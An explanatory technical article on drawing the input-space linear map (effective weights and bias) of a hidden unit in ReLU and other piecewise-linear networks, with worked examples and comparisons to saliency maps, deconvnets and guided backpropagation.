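# Visualising the linear map of a hidden unit in a piecewise-linear network

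## What a linear piece of a network is

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each thing the photograph might show. The hidden units lie between the input and the output. Each is simple, but a network may have thousands or millions of them, and it is rarely obvious what any one of them responds to.

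Around almost every input, each output and hidden unit of a network built from piecewise-linear units computes a weighted sum of the input plus a constant. When the input is an image, each weight in a unit's sum applies to one pixel, so one can calculate the weights exactly for a given input and draw them as a picture. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes this technique, although it is not the paper's main subject.

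### Units, layers and activation functions

A hidden unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and adds one more number, the bias. The total is the unit's pre-activation. The unit then applies an activation function to the pre-activation to produce its output. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed afterwards. Units are arranged in layers. Those in the first hidden layer receive the network's input, those in the second receive the outputs of the first, and so on up to the output of the network.

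A network needs an activation function between its layers because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. Without one, a stack of twenty layers could do no more than a single layer. Older networks used smooth S-shaped curves, such as the hyperbolic tangent. The simpler rectifier, or ReLU (rectified linear unit), returns max(0, z), where z is the pre-activation. A unit with a positive pre-activation is on and passes the value along unchanged, while any other unit is off and outputs zero. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) found that networks of rectifiers performed as well as or better than networks using the hyperbolic tangent, despite the rectifier's sharp corner at zero.

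The maxout unit, which Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues introduced in *Maxout Networks* (2013), is closely related to the rectifier. It computes k weighted sums of the same inputs, each with its own weights and bias, and outputs the largest. The number k is the unit's rank. With k = 2 and one of the sums fixed at zero, a maxout unit is a rectifier. If the two sums are z and −z, it returns the absolute value of z. The survey *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) lists some comparisons that favour maxout and others that favour the plain ReLU, and notes that maxout needs many more parameters and trains more slowly. Both units can be drawn in the same way, except that for maxout one keeps track of which sum is largest instead of whether the unit is on.

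### Why only the first layer is easy to draw

MNIST is a standard test set of handwritten digits, stored as greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. A first-layer unit connected to every pixel has 784 weights, one per pixel. Arranging these weights in the same grid, with light squares for positive weights and dark squares for negative ones, gives an image that researchers usually call the unit's filter. The filter acts as a template, in that the pre-activation is high when the digit is bright where the filter is light and dark where the filter is dark.

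Such pictures were already routine by 2009, when Erhan, Bengio and colleagues wrote *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. First-layer units tend to become stroke detectors when trained on digits and edge detectors when trained on patches of natural photographs. The same holds for convolutional networks, which apply one small set of weights at every position in the image. According to *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, their first layers reliably consist of Gabor filters (small striped patches that respond to edges at one angle) and detectors of colour contrast. Each of the k sums in a maxout unit has its own weights, so Goodfellow and colleagues needed a row of images for each unit when they displayed the first-layer filters of a maxout network trained on MNIST.

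The weights of a second-layer unit cannot be viewed as an image in this way. If the first layer has 1,000 units, the second-layer unit has 1,000 weights, and each refers to a unit rather than a place in the image, so there is no grid to lay them out in. Reordering the first-layer units along with their connections would leave the network's function unchanged but turn any "image" of the second-layer weights into different noise. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) note that people seldom look at weights beyond the first layer. One obstacle they describe is lack of context, because a weight between two hidden units means little until one knows what both units respond to.

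So a picture of a higher unit in terms of pixels has to take into account the units below it, and what those units transmit depends on which of them are on.

### From a fixed pattern to an affine map

An input's activation pattern in a rectifier network records which hidden units are on and which are off. With the pattern fixed, each unit multiplies its pre-activation by a constant, 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. Each layer is then an affine map, meaning a set of weighted sums plus constants. The whole network is affine too, because a chain of affine maps is affine. The same is true of convolutional rectifier networks, because convolution is itself a weighted sum.

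*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) defines a linear region as the set of all inputs that share an activation pattern. Within one region, the pre-activation of any given hidden unit equals u·x + c, where x is the input, u is a list of numbers as long as the input (the unit's effective weights) and c is a constant (its effective bias). The pair (u, c) is the unit's linear map in that region. Since u has one entry per pixel, it can be displayed as an image, whatever layer the unit is in.

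A very small network makes this concrete. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through one with two inputs, two hidden layers of three rectifiers each, and all biases zero. Call the inputs p and q. The pre-activations of the first layer are p, q and −q. Consider the first unit of the second layer, which has weights −1, 1 and −1 on the three units below. Its pre-activation is

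−max(0, p) + max(0, q) − max(0, −q),

and four inputs, one from each quadrant of the plane, give the following.

| Input (p, q) | First-layer units that are on | Pre-activation of the second-layer unit | Effective weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | first and second | −p + q | (−1, 1) |
| (−1, 3) | second | q | (0, 1) |
| (−1, −3) | third | q | (0, 1) |
| (1, −3) | first and third | −p + q | (−1, 1) |

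The unit has two linear maps, and only the sign of p determines which one applies. When q goes from positive to negative, the second first-layer unit turns off and the third turns on, but the map stays the same because the two changes cancel out. A change in the activation pattern can therefore change the map but doesn't have to. Units in the same layer or above don't affect the map, so a unit low in a deep network keeps one map across many regions.

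A network with N rectifiers has at most 2^N on/off patterns, and Montúfar and colleagues give this as an upper bound on the number of regions. Real networks have far fewer. The six-unit example could in principle have 64 patterns, but the second and third units of its first layer can never both be on, and Stargalla and colleagues find that only seven patterns occur. Two of those occur only along half-lines, which have no area, so five regions fill the plane. Serra and colleagues draw in full another six-unit network, with three layers of two units, that cuts the plane into 20 regions.

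The geometry explains part of the shortfall. A first-layer unit switches on or off across a straight line in the plane (a hyperplane when there are more than two inputs), and two lines make at most four regions. Within each of those regions, a second-layer unit also switches across a straight line. That line may bend where it meets a first-layer line, because the effective weights from the input to the unit can change there. On a boundary, some pre-activation is zero and two maps may meet, so the claim of an exact affine function holds around almost every input, but not all.

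Stargalla and colleagues count six definitions of "linear region" in the literature that do not agree. Montúfar and colleagues use a different one from Serra's, in which a region is a largest connected set on which the function of the whole network is linear. Neighbouring sets with different patterns then merge if the output is the same function on both, which reduces the five regions of the small example to three. The definition by pattern is more convenient for pictures of hidden units, because a pattern determines the map of every unit in the network.

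### Counting regions to explain depth

Interest in these regions came from trying to explain why networks with many layers do better, even though a network with a single, sufficiently large hidden layer can approximate practically any function. In 2013 Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio proposed comparing networks by the number of linear regions they can produce. They showed that, in the limit of many layers, deep rectifier networks can divide the input space into exponentially more regions than a single layer with the same number of units. The 2014 paper, with Cho as a fourth author, strengthened the result so that it also applies to networks of moderate depth.

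The size of the gap is easy to work out from their formulas. With n₀ inputs, one layer of N rectifiers can produce at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n₀)

regions, where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of N. For two inputs and 30 units that comes to 466. Put the same 30 units into three layers of ten, and the lower bound in the 2014 paper guarantees that some choice of weights yields at least 35,000. The lower layers bring this about by sending separate parts of the input to the same values, so that whatever the upper layers compute is repeated in each part. In a small experiment with a wavy boundary between two classes, Montúfar and colleagues compared 20 units in one layer with 20 units in two layers of ten. The single layer misclassified 123 examples and the two-layer network 24.

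The number of linear regions is a limited explanation of why depth helps. Serra and colleagues proved that when a network has at least as many inputs as hidden units, a single hidden layer can reach more regions than a deep network with the same number of units spread evenly over its layers. Images have many inputs, so this case is not unusual for small networks that process them.

The pictures do not depend on who is right about depth. The 2014 paper introduced them to check whether a trained network treats separate parts of its input alike, as the paper's construction does. This required seeing what a unit computes on its different linear pieces, which can be done without listing the pieces first. One starts from an example, notes which linear piece each layer uses for it, and reads off the resulting weights. The paper calls the technique "a byproduct of our theoretical analysis" and tries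 it on a network trained to recognise facial expressions.

Starting from an example also keeps the computation small, because finding the pattern at one given input takes a single run of the network. Stargalla and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can count the regions exactly in polynomial time, even for networks with one hidden layer.

### Earlier pictures of higher units

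Researchers had wanted input-space pictures of higher units for some years, and had relied on approximations. Much of that work concerned deep belief networks, which learn to model unlabelled data one layer at a time and whose units have smooth activation functions. In 2008 Lee, Ekanadham and Ng trained a two-layer network of this sort on 14 by 14 patches of natural images (*Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*). They pictured each second-layer unit by adding up the first-layer filters, each multiplied by the weight connecting it to the unit. Many of the pictures showed extended contours, corners and junctions of edges. This was roughly what the researchers hoped to find, because they were comparing the network with an area of the visual cortex that responds to angles.

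Erhan and colleagues called the method simple and efficient but had three complaints. The version they describe keeps only the filters with the strongest connections, and there is no obvious rule for how many to keep (they settled on 100, by eye). Dropping the other filters can be misleading. The sum also bypasses the nonlinearities between layers.

The six-unit network shows why the last complaint is the serious one for rectifiers. Its first-layer filters are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the second-layer unit weights them by −1, 1 and −1. The weighted sum, with no filters dropped, is (−1, 2). But the unit's effective weights are either (−1, 1) or (0, 1), depending on the input. They are never (−1, 2), because that would require all three first-layer units to be on at once, and no input can turn them all on.

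The same thing happens in large networks. Voss and colleagues often multiply the weights of successive layers while ignoring the nonlinearities. They find the result useful, but report that it fails for some units in an image network called InceptionV1. These units detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Fine texture at a given spot excites such a unit in one arrangement and inhibits it in the other. The two effects cancel in the multiplied weights, so the unit appears not to respond to fine texture at that spot, even though it responds strongly.

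Erhan and colleagues preferred a method they named activation maximisation, which avoids multiplying weights. It starts from random pixels and changes them step by step to raise the unit's pre-activation, while keeping the norm of the input fixed. For a first-layer unit, this recovers the filter. For third-layer units, they tried nine random starting points each and were surprised that most led to roughly the same image. That image is the input the unit responds to most, or close to it, but it does not show how the unit weighs the pixels of an ordinary photograph.

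Their report also comes very near the later technique. They wrote out the derivative of a second-layer unit with respect to the input and noticed that it is Lee's weighted sum of filters, except that each filter is also multiplied by the slope of its own unit's activation function at that input. With S-shaped units, the slope varies continuously with the input, so the corrected sum is only a local approximation. A rectifier's slope is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so the corrected sum is exact across the whole linear region.

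## Computing the effective weights of a unit at one input

For a second-layer rectifier, the effective weights at a given input are a weighted sum of the filters of the active first-layer units. For a unit in a higher layer, the calculation leaves out the inactive units at every layer between that unit and the input, and the effective bias leaves out the same units.

### The formulas for u and c

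Let W₁ be the weight matrix of the first layer, with one row per unit, and let b₁ be the list of its biases. For an input x, the pre-activations of the first layer are z₁ = W₁x + b₁. At this one input, the rectifiers act on z₁ like a diagonal matrix D₁ with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The layer's output is therefore D₁z₁, and the pre-activations of the second layer are

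z₂ = W₂D₁z₁ + b₂ = W₂D₁W₁x + W₂D₁b₁ + b₂.

Substituting once more gives the third layer:

z₃ = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

However many layers there are, x appears once, with a single product of matrices in front of it. Unit j of layer l uses only row j of W_l, so its effective weights are

u = (row j of W_l) D_(l−1) W_(l−1) … D₁ W₁.

Montúfar and colleagues print this formula and remark that one can compute the bias in a similar way. The effective bias consists of all the terms that do not contain x:

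c = (bias of unit j) + (row j of W_l) × [D_(l−1) b_(l−1) + D_(l−1) W_(l−1) D_(l−2) b_(l−2) + … + D_(l−1) W_(l−1) … W₂ D₁ b₁].

The bias of a lower unit thus passes up through the same weights and switches as any other signal, and it contributes nothing if its own unit is off. Neither formula depends on whether unit j is on, so a unit that is off at x still has a pre-activation there, and we can draw its map.

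*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) describes the same product as a sum over paths. Each path from a pixel to the unit contributes the product of the weights along it if every intermediate unit on the path is on, and zero otherwise. The entry of u for that pixel is the sum of these contributions. A third-layer unit above two layers of 1,000 units has a million paths from each pixel, and a single intermediate unit that is off removes a thousand of them from the sum.

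### The procedure

Nobody has to list the paths, because the matrix product adds them up. The calculation starts at the unit and works down to the input:

1. Run the network on x. Store the pre-activations of every layer below the unit, along with the pre-activation z of the unit itself.
2. Mark each lower unit as on if its pre-activation is positive and off otherwise.
3. Start with r equal to row j of W_l and c equal to the unit's own bias. Then, for each layer k from l−1 down to 1, set the entries of r that belong to off units to zero, add r·b_k to c, and replace r with rW_k. After the first layer, r is u.
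4. Compute u·x + c and compare it with z. The two should agree up to rounding error.

A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, is small enough to do by hand. Its first layer has three rectifiers,

h₁ = max(0, x₁), h₂ = max(0, −x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₂ − 1),

and a second-layer unit has the pre-activation z = h₁ + h₂ − h₃. The rows of W₁ are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), the first-layer biases are 0, 0 and −1, and the second-layer unit has the weights (1, 1, −1) and no bias.

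At the input (3, 2), the first-layer pre-activations are 3, −3 and 1, so h₂ is off. Setting its entry to zero turns the row (1, 1, −1) into (1, 0, −1). Multiplying that row by the biases gives c = (−1)(−1) = 1, and multiplying it by W₁ gives u = (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1). As a check, u · x + c = 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, which matches the forward pass, 3 + 0 − 1 = 2.

The three rectifiers divide the plane into four regions, each with a different on/off pattern. The other four possible patterns cover no area, because h₁ and h₂ are never on together and both are off only on the line x₁ = 0.

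| Region | Units on | u | c | Example input | z there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 1 | h₁, h₃ | (1, −1) | 1 | (3, 2) | 2 |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ > 1 | h₂, h₃ | (−1, −1) | 1 | (−3, 2) | 2 |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ < 1 | h₁ | (1, 0) | 0 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 1 | h₂ | (−1, 0) | 0 | (−2, 0) | 2 |

All four examples have the same pre-activation but different maps, so z alone does not determine the map. At (2, 0), a small change in x₂ has no effect on z, whereas at (3, 2), a small increase in x₂ lowers z by the same amount.

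The constant is easy to forget because some accounts leave it out. In *Unveiling the Training Dynamics of ReLU Networks through a Linear Lens*, Ye (2025) writes the whole network as a single matrix times x, which is exact because Ye's networks have no biases. In the worked network, omitting the constant would give 1 at (3, 2) instead of 2.

### What the check can miss

The comparison in step 4 is useful only if c is computed from the biases. If c is computed by subtraction, as z − u·x, the comparison succeeds even when u is wrong. In either case, one can test the map by comparing it with the forward pass at a second input that has the same activation pattern. In the worked network, for example, the same units are on at (4, 5) as at (3, 2). At (4, 5), the map computed from (3, 2) gives 4 − 5 + 1 = 0, and the forward pass gives 4 + 0 − 4 = 0.

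Dropout, a training method that switches off a random selection of units on every pass, is a common reason for the check to fail. If it is still on, the forward pass that gives z and the pass that gives u use different sets of units. When Armenta left dropout on in AlexNet, an image classifier, the mismatch was 0.9 times the largest class score. Putting the network in test mode removes the problem.

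### Switched linear projections

The formulas apply to every unit in the network, although Montúfar and colleagues gave them in an appendix on visualisation. *Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability* (Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson, 2019) states the result as a theorem about an arbitrary neuron. The argument starts from the observation that a neuron whose output is always zero can be removed without changing the network's output. A rectifier that is off at a particular input outputs zero there, so it can be removed in the same way for that input. Removing all such neurons leaves only a chain of affine maps.

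The theorem then gives the pre-activation v of any neuron as v = x·ŵ + b̂, where ŵ is the switched weight vector and b̂ is the switched bias. They are called switched because both change when neurons in lower layers switch on or off. In the notation used here, v is z, ŵ is u and b̂ is c. The proof substitutes layer by layer, as in the derivation above. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) has a matching theorem for a network's prediction, which gives a closed-form linear model for each activation pattern.

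The printed formula for b̂ in the 2019 theorem omits a mask that the proof requires. It masks the biases of the lower layers but not those of the last hidden layer. In the worked network at (2, 0), h₃ is off, so its bias should not count. Implementing the formula as printed gives c = 1 instead of 0, and the check returns 3 instead of the actual pre-activation, 2.

A unit's effective bias can vary widely between inputs. *Switched Linear Projections and Inactive State Sensitivity for Deep Neural Network Interpretability* (2019), another version of the paper, computes the maps of several hidden units in a small convolutional network trained on MNIST. One unit in the fully connected layer had an effective bias of −45.1 for an image of a 7 and 5.7 for an image of a 0. For an image of a 2, its pre-activation and its effective bias were both 0.074, so the weighted sum of the pixels added nothing.

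### Why one backward pass is enough

Inside a linear region the pre-activation is u·x + c, so its gradient with respect to the input x is u, the unit's effective weights. The chain rule also gives u. The diagonal entries of each D are the slopes of the rectifiers, so a backward pass multiplies by exactly the matrices in the formula for u. For a whole layer, the weight matrix of a region is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) makes this point for network outputs.

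Szymanski and colleagues add this as a corollary to their theorem and give the bias as b̂ = v − x·ŵ. Step 3 of the procedure therefore takes one call to any library that does automatic differentiation, which is also used to train networks. Gradient saliency maps begin with the same kind of call, usually on an output score.

The effective weights are the gradient of the unit's pre-activation with respect to the input, rather than the gradient of its output. When the unit is off, its output is locally constant, so the output's gradient is a blank image even though the pre-activation still has a linear map. For an output unit, the gradient is likewise that of the raw score rather than the softmax probability, because softmax is not piecewise linear.

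The same backward pass can supply c without subtraction. Srinivas and Fleuret showed in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) that the output of a ReLU network equals the input times the gradient with respect to the input, plus the biases times the gradient with respect to the biases. If the network ends at the unit, the bias term is c. At (3, 2) in the worked network, the gradient of z with respect to the three first-layer biases is (1, 0, −1), and its dot product with the biases (0, 0, −1) is 1, as before. Because u and c now come from separate gradients, step 4 is a real check again.

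### What it costs

The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that a gradient takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times as much. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that the multiple is often four to five. The multiple doesn't grow with the number of pixels. The main drawback is memory use, because the backward pass needs intermediate values from every layer.

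Working backwards from the unit takes little computation because r stays a single row throughout. Suppose a network has 784 inputs and 1,000 units in each of its first two layers. To go back from one third-layer unit, we multiply a row by a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and then by a 1,000 by 784 matrix, which takes about 1.8 million multiplications. Starting at the input end and forming W₂D₁W₁ first would take 784 million for that product alone.

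Each backward pass yields one row of the Jacobian, so computing the maps for a whole layer of M units takes M passes, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains. Armenta compared three ways to compute the full matrix for a network's class scores: multiplying the masked matrices, sending one input coordinate at a time through the network with its activation pattern fixed, and running one backward pass per class. On a small network, all three agreed to within rounding error.

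Backward passes are much faster than sending coordinates through the network. With 1,000 classes and colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, the full matrix requires either 150,528 coordinates or 1,000 backward passes. Armenta estimates that, on a CPU, the coordinates take 8,475 seconds per image and the backward passes take 29 seconds. A picture of one unit requires only one row, which takes about 0.03 seconds with a backward pass. The full matrix has 150 million entries for each image.

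To compute the matrix itself, one can leave out the units that are off. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, keep only the rows and columns of each weight matrix that belong to active neurons, then multiply across the layers. This could remove most of the weights, since an average of 17% of the 38,144 units in the MNIST network of Szymanski and colleagues were on for a given image. If 170 units were on in each of two layers of 1,000, the number of weights between them would fall from a million to 28,900.

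### Other kinds of layer

The derivation so far covers fully connected layers of rectifiers. In *Mad Max*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) proved that many other layers have the same form. At a given input, such a layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix and adds a vector, both chosen according to the input. They use this to write out the affine maps of entire convolutional and residual networks. Extending the procedure to a new kind of layer requires knowing which matrix and vector that layer uses at x.

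The same method works for **convolution**, because a convolutional layer is a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero and groups of connections share the same values. Its weight matrix doesn't need to be written out, since a library's backward pass multiplies by it implicitly. A convolutional unit has effective weights only for the pixels it connects to, and the rest of its picture is blank. In the MNIST network just mentioned, a unit in the second convolutional layer connects to a patch of at most 14 by 14 pixels, so at least three quarters of its 28 by 28 picture is blank. Average pooling, which replaces each small window of values with its mean, is also a fixed weighted sum.

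**Max pooling** keeps only the largest value in each window. If the units in a window output 0.2, 1.5, 0.7 and 0, the layer passes on 1.5, and small changes to the other three have no effect. Szymanski and colleagues therefore count those other units as inactive, even the ones with positive outputs. In the backward pass, the unit with the largest output receives the window's entry of r, and the others receive zero. The maps can also change where two units tie for the largest value, which adds boundaries to those of the rectifiers. A tie at zero between units that are all off doesn't affect the maps, since whichever unit is selected, its own switch blocks the signal.

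Leaky ReLU multiplies negative pre-activations by a small positive number instead of replacing them with zero, so the diagonal of D holds that number for each unit with a negative pre-activation. With a leak of 0.1 in the worked network, h₂ outputs −0.3 at (3, 2), and the effective weights become (1, 0) + 0.1 × (−1, 0) − (0, 1) = (0.9, −1), with c still 1. As a check, 2.7 − 2 + 1 = 1.7, which equals 3 − 0.3 − 1. *Batch Normalization Explained* (2022) treats the absolute value the same way, with −1 as the slope below zero.

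The pieces of all these functions pass through the origin when extended. The flat pieces of hard tanh, which clips its input to the range from −1 to 1, do not. A hard-tanh unit with a pre-activation of 3 outputs 1, and a small change in the pre-activation doesn't change that output. Its slope is therefore 0, and the output of 1 belongs in c, multiplied by the unit's entry in r. Dividing the output by the pre-activation would incorrectly give a slope of 1/3. This shortcut works for ReLU and leaky ReLU, but Armenta shows that it fails for hard tanh.

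Maxout units need no mask. The calculation uses only the weights and bias of the largest sum in each maxout unit below the unit of interest. If the unit of interest is itself a maxout unit, each of its sums has its own pair (u, c), and the largest sum is the unit's output. In the worked network, h₁ + h₂ is the absolute value of x₁, so a single maxout unit with the sums x₁ and −x₁ could replace both rectifiers. At (3, 2), x₁ is the larger sum, and u is again (1, −1).

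**Skip connections** carry the input of a block of layers around the block and add it to the block's output. On the way back, one copy of r goes through the block, another goes around it, and the two results add up. Ye describes this as adding an identity matrix to the block's effective weights. Even if every unit inside the block is off, the copy that goes around arrives unchanged. Some networks join the block's input and output end to end instead of adding them, and then r splits into the matching parts. Armenta's sum over paths covers both designs.

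**Batch normalisation** depends on whether the network is in training. During training, the layer rescales each pre-activation using the mean and variance of the current batch of images, so the result for one image depends on the others. At test time it uses a stored mean μ and variance σ² and computes

γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β,

where γ and β are trained numbers and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Everything in this expression except z is a constant, so the step is affine. One can fold it into the layer before it by multiplying the unit's weights and bias by γ/√(σ² + ε) and then adding β − γμ/√(σ² + ε) to the bias. The stored mean thus contributes to c along with β, and for this reason Srinivas and Fleuret count running averages among a network's implicit biases.

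Ye lists batch and layer normalisation among the components that rule out an exact calculation, but batch normalisation does so only during training. Layer normalisation computes its mean and variance from the current input even at test time, so the exact formulas do not apply to it. They also do not apply to smooth activation functions.

### Inputs exactly on a boundary

When the pre-activation of a lower unit is exactly zero, the rectifier's slope is undefined, because it is 0 on one side and 1 on the other. The procedure above treats the unit as off, so it uses a slope of 0.

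Sometimes either choice gives a valid map. At (2, 1) in the worked network, the pre-activation of h₃ is zero. Counting h₃ as off gives u = (1, 0) and c = 0, the map of the region below, and counting it as on gives u = (1, −1) and c = 1, the map of the region above. Both maps give the correct value, 2, at this point.

The problem is worse at (0, 2), where h₁ and h₂ both have a pre-activation of zero. Treating both as off gives u = (0, −1) and c = 1. This map passes the check, since −2 + 1 = −1 is the right value, but no region of the network has it. This u implies that changing x₁ has no effect, whereas z rises whether x₁ increases or decreases.

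The gradient can even be wrong where the function has no corner. Armenta gives the example

g(x) = max(0, x − 1) − max(0, 1 − x) + 1,

which equals x everywhere and so has slope 1 everywhere. At x = 1 both rectifiers have a pre-activation of zero. With the usual choice, the calculation returns a slope of 0 and a constant of 1, and these still add up to the correct value.

In theory, an input drawn at random from a continuous range has no chance of landing on a boundary, but computers round numbers, so a pre-activation can come out as exactly zero. In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) varied the slope at zero in several image classifiers and saw considerable changes in the results of backpropagation about half of the time at 32-bit precision. They studied training, where a gradient usually combines many images, so the problem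 should arise less often in a picture made from a single image. Exact zeros can also come from the data, since a convolutional unit with no bias has a pre-activation of exactly zero wherever its patch of an MNIST image is entirely black.

If a pre-activation stored in step 1 is exactly zero, the input may lie on a boundary between linear regions. Repeating the forward pass at 64-bit precision may show that rounding caused the zero. If the zero remains, one can shift the input slightly to either side of the boundary and draw the maps of both neighbouring regions.

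## Choosing between effective weights, saliency maps and deconvolution

A unit's effective weights are computed by a backward pass through the network, as are three other well-known pictures, the saliency map, the deconvnet picture and guided backpropagation. All three appeared in 2013 and 2014, around the same time as the paper by Montúfar and colleagues. The methods use nearly identical calculations but produce different pictures, mainly because of how they pass the signal back through a rectifier.

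### Projecting a unit's activity back to the image

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to know what pattern in an image had caused a given unit to respond. They took a trained image classifier and attached a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, to each of its layers. The deconvnet has no weights of its own to train. It starts from the activity of one unit and approximately reverses the classifier's operations, layer by layer, back to the pixels.

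The procedure begins with an ordinary forward pass on an image. It then sets every activation in the chosen layer to zero, except that of the unit under study, and repeats three steps until it reaches the pixels:

1. **Unpool.** Max pooling discards all but the maxima, so nothing can invert it exactly. The forward pass therefore records where each maximum was, in variables called switches. On the way back, the value returns to that position and the rest of the window gets zeros.
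2. **Rectify.** The signal goes through a ReLU, which removes its negative entries. The classifier's own activations are never negative, and Zeiler and Fergus wanted the reconstructed ones to be valid in the same sense.
3. **Filter.** The signal goes through the transposed filters of the layer, which means flipping each filter vertically and horizontally. In a fully connected layer this is the familiar step of replacing r with rW.

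Because the switches belong to one particular image, the result looks like a small piece of that image, with some structures stronger than others.

One such picture shows little of the range of inputs that activate a unit. A convolutional filter produces a grid of outputs, called its feature map. For each feature map, Zeiler and Fergus found the nine strongest activations in the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They projected each of the nine separately and printed the projections next to the original image patches. For one feature map in the fifth layer, the patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections highlighted the grass in the background. The pictures showed corners and colour edges in the second layer, textures in the third, dog faces in the fourth and whole objects in the fifth.

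Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to improve AlexNet. Its second-layer projections contained aliasing artefacts, false patterns that come from sampling too coarsely. They traced the artefacts to the first layer, which moved its filters four pixels at a time. Halving that step and shrinking the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 produced cleaner pictures and better classification.

As a check, they slid a grey square over the image and watched the activity of a feature map. The activity fell sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in the projection, which is good evidence that the projection shows the right region. But the square was big enough to hide a dog's face, so the check could not show whether the detail within the region was right, and later work found problems with that detail.

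### The saliency map and its relation to the deconvnet

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) asked which pixels of an image most influence the score for a class. If the score were a linear function w·x + b, the size of each weight would measure this influence. For a deep network, they approximated the score near the given image by its first-order Taylor expansion, in which w is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. The saliency map consists of the absolute values of the entries of w. A colour image has three entries per pixel, so the map keeps the largest of the three absolute values.

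In a piecewise-linear network this approximation is exact throughout the linear region, and w is the vector of effective weights of the output unit. The constant b does not affect the map. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) incorrectly gives b as the score at the image itself. In the worked network of the previous section, that would make b equal to 2 at (3, 2) instead of 1.

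Simonyan and colleagues expected the most influential pixels to lie on the object, and they tested this in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. They used the saliency map to seed a colour-based segmentation and drew a box around the result. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. However, their network was trained only on class labels, not bounding boxes, and it did better than their fully supervised entry from the previous year, which had an error of 50.0%.

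The same paper compares the gradient with the deconvnet for each type of layer. At a convolution, both methods convolve the backward signal with the flipped filter. At a max-pooling layer, the deconvnet's switches send the signal to the same unit as the gradient does. The methods differ at a rectifier, where the gradient passes if the unit's pre-activation was positive in the forward pass, whereas the deconvnet passes only the positive values of the backward signal.

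The deconvnet picture is not a special case of the gradient, and the small difference in how the two methods handle the rectifier can change the result completely. Simonyan and colleagues call the deconvnet's handling "slightly different" and conclude that gradient pictures generalise the deconvnet, since they can be computed for units in any layer. That conclusion is fair only as a statement about layers.

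### Three ways back through a rectifier

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) trained an image classifier without max pooling. It therefore had no switches, and the deconvnet failed to produce recognisable structure for its higher layers. They argued that a unit in a lower layer responds to roughly one pattern, which one can reconstruct without looking at any image, while a unit in a higher layer responds to many different images, so the backward pass needs information about the specific image.

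Guided backpropagation combines the rules used for saliency maps and deconvolution. A signal passes back through a rectifier only if the unit was on in the forward pass and the signal itself is positive. The second condition excludes lower units that reduce the activity of the unit being visualised.

The worked network shows what each rule does. Its first-layer filters are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). At the input (3, 2), h₁ and h₃ are on and h₂ is off. The second-layer unit computes z = h₁ + h₂ − h₃, so the backward signals arriving at the three first-layer units are 1, 1 and −1.

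| Picture | A signal passes the rectifier if | Signals left at h₁, h₂, h₃ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective weights | the unit is on | 1, 0, −1 | (1, −1) |
| Saliency map | the unit is on (absolute values at the end) | 1, 0, −1 | (1, 1) |
| Guided backpropagation | the unit is on and the signal is positive | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| Deconvnet | the signal is positive | 1, 1, 0 | (0, 0) |

All four calculations here start with a signal of 1. Zeiler and Fergus start with the unit's activation, which would be 2, but this only changes the overall scale.

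The effective weights show that z rises with x₁ and falls with x₂ at the same rate. The saliency map shows the correct rates but not whether z rises or falls. Guided backpropagation blocks the negative signal at h₃, the only route from x₂ to the unit, so x₂ appears to have no influence.

The deconvnet also blocks h₃, but it lets a signal through h₂, which is off and contributes nothing to z. The filters of h₁ and h₂ are opposites, so they cancel and the picture is blank, even though the unit responds to both inputs. The deconvnet uses only the switches from the forward pass, and this network has none, so the picture is blank at every other input as well.

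Max pooling changes the deconvnet's picture. Suppose the unit computed max(h₁, h₂) − h₃ instead. One of h₁ and h₂ is always zero, so their maximum equals their sum and z is the same function as before. At (3, 2) the pooling switch points to h₁, so the deconvnet sends the signal back to h₁ alone and draws (1, 0), as guided backpropagation does. The effective weights are (1, −1) in both versions. Rewiring a network can therefore change a deconvnet picture even if the network still computes the same function.

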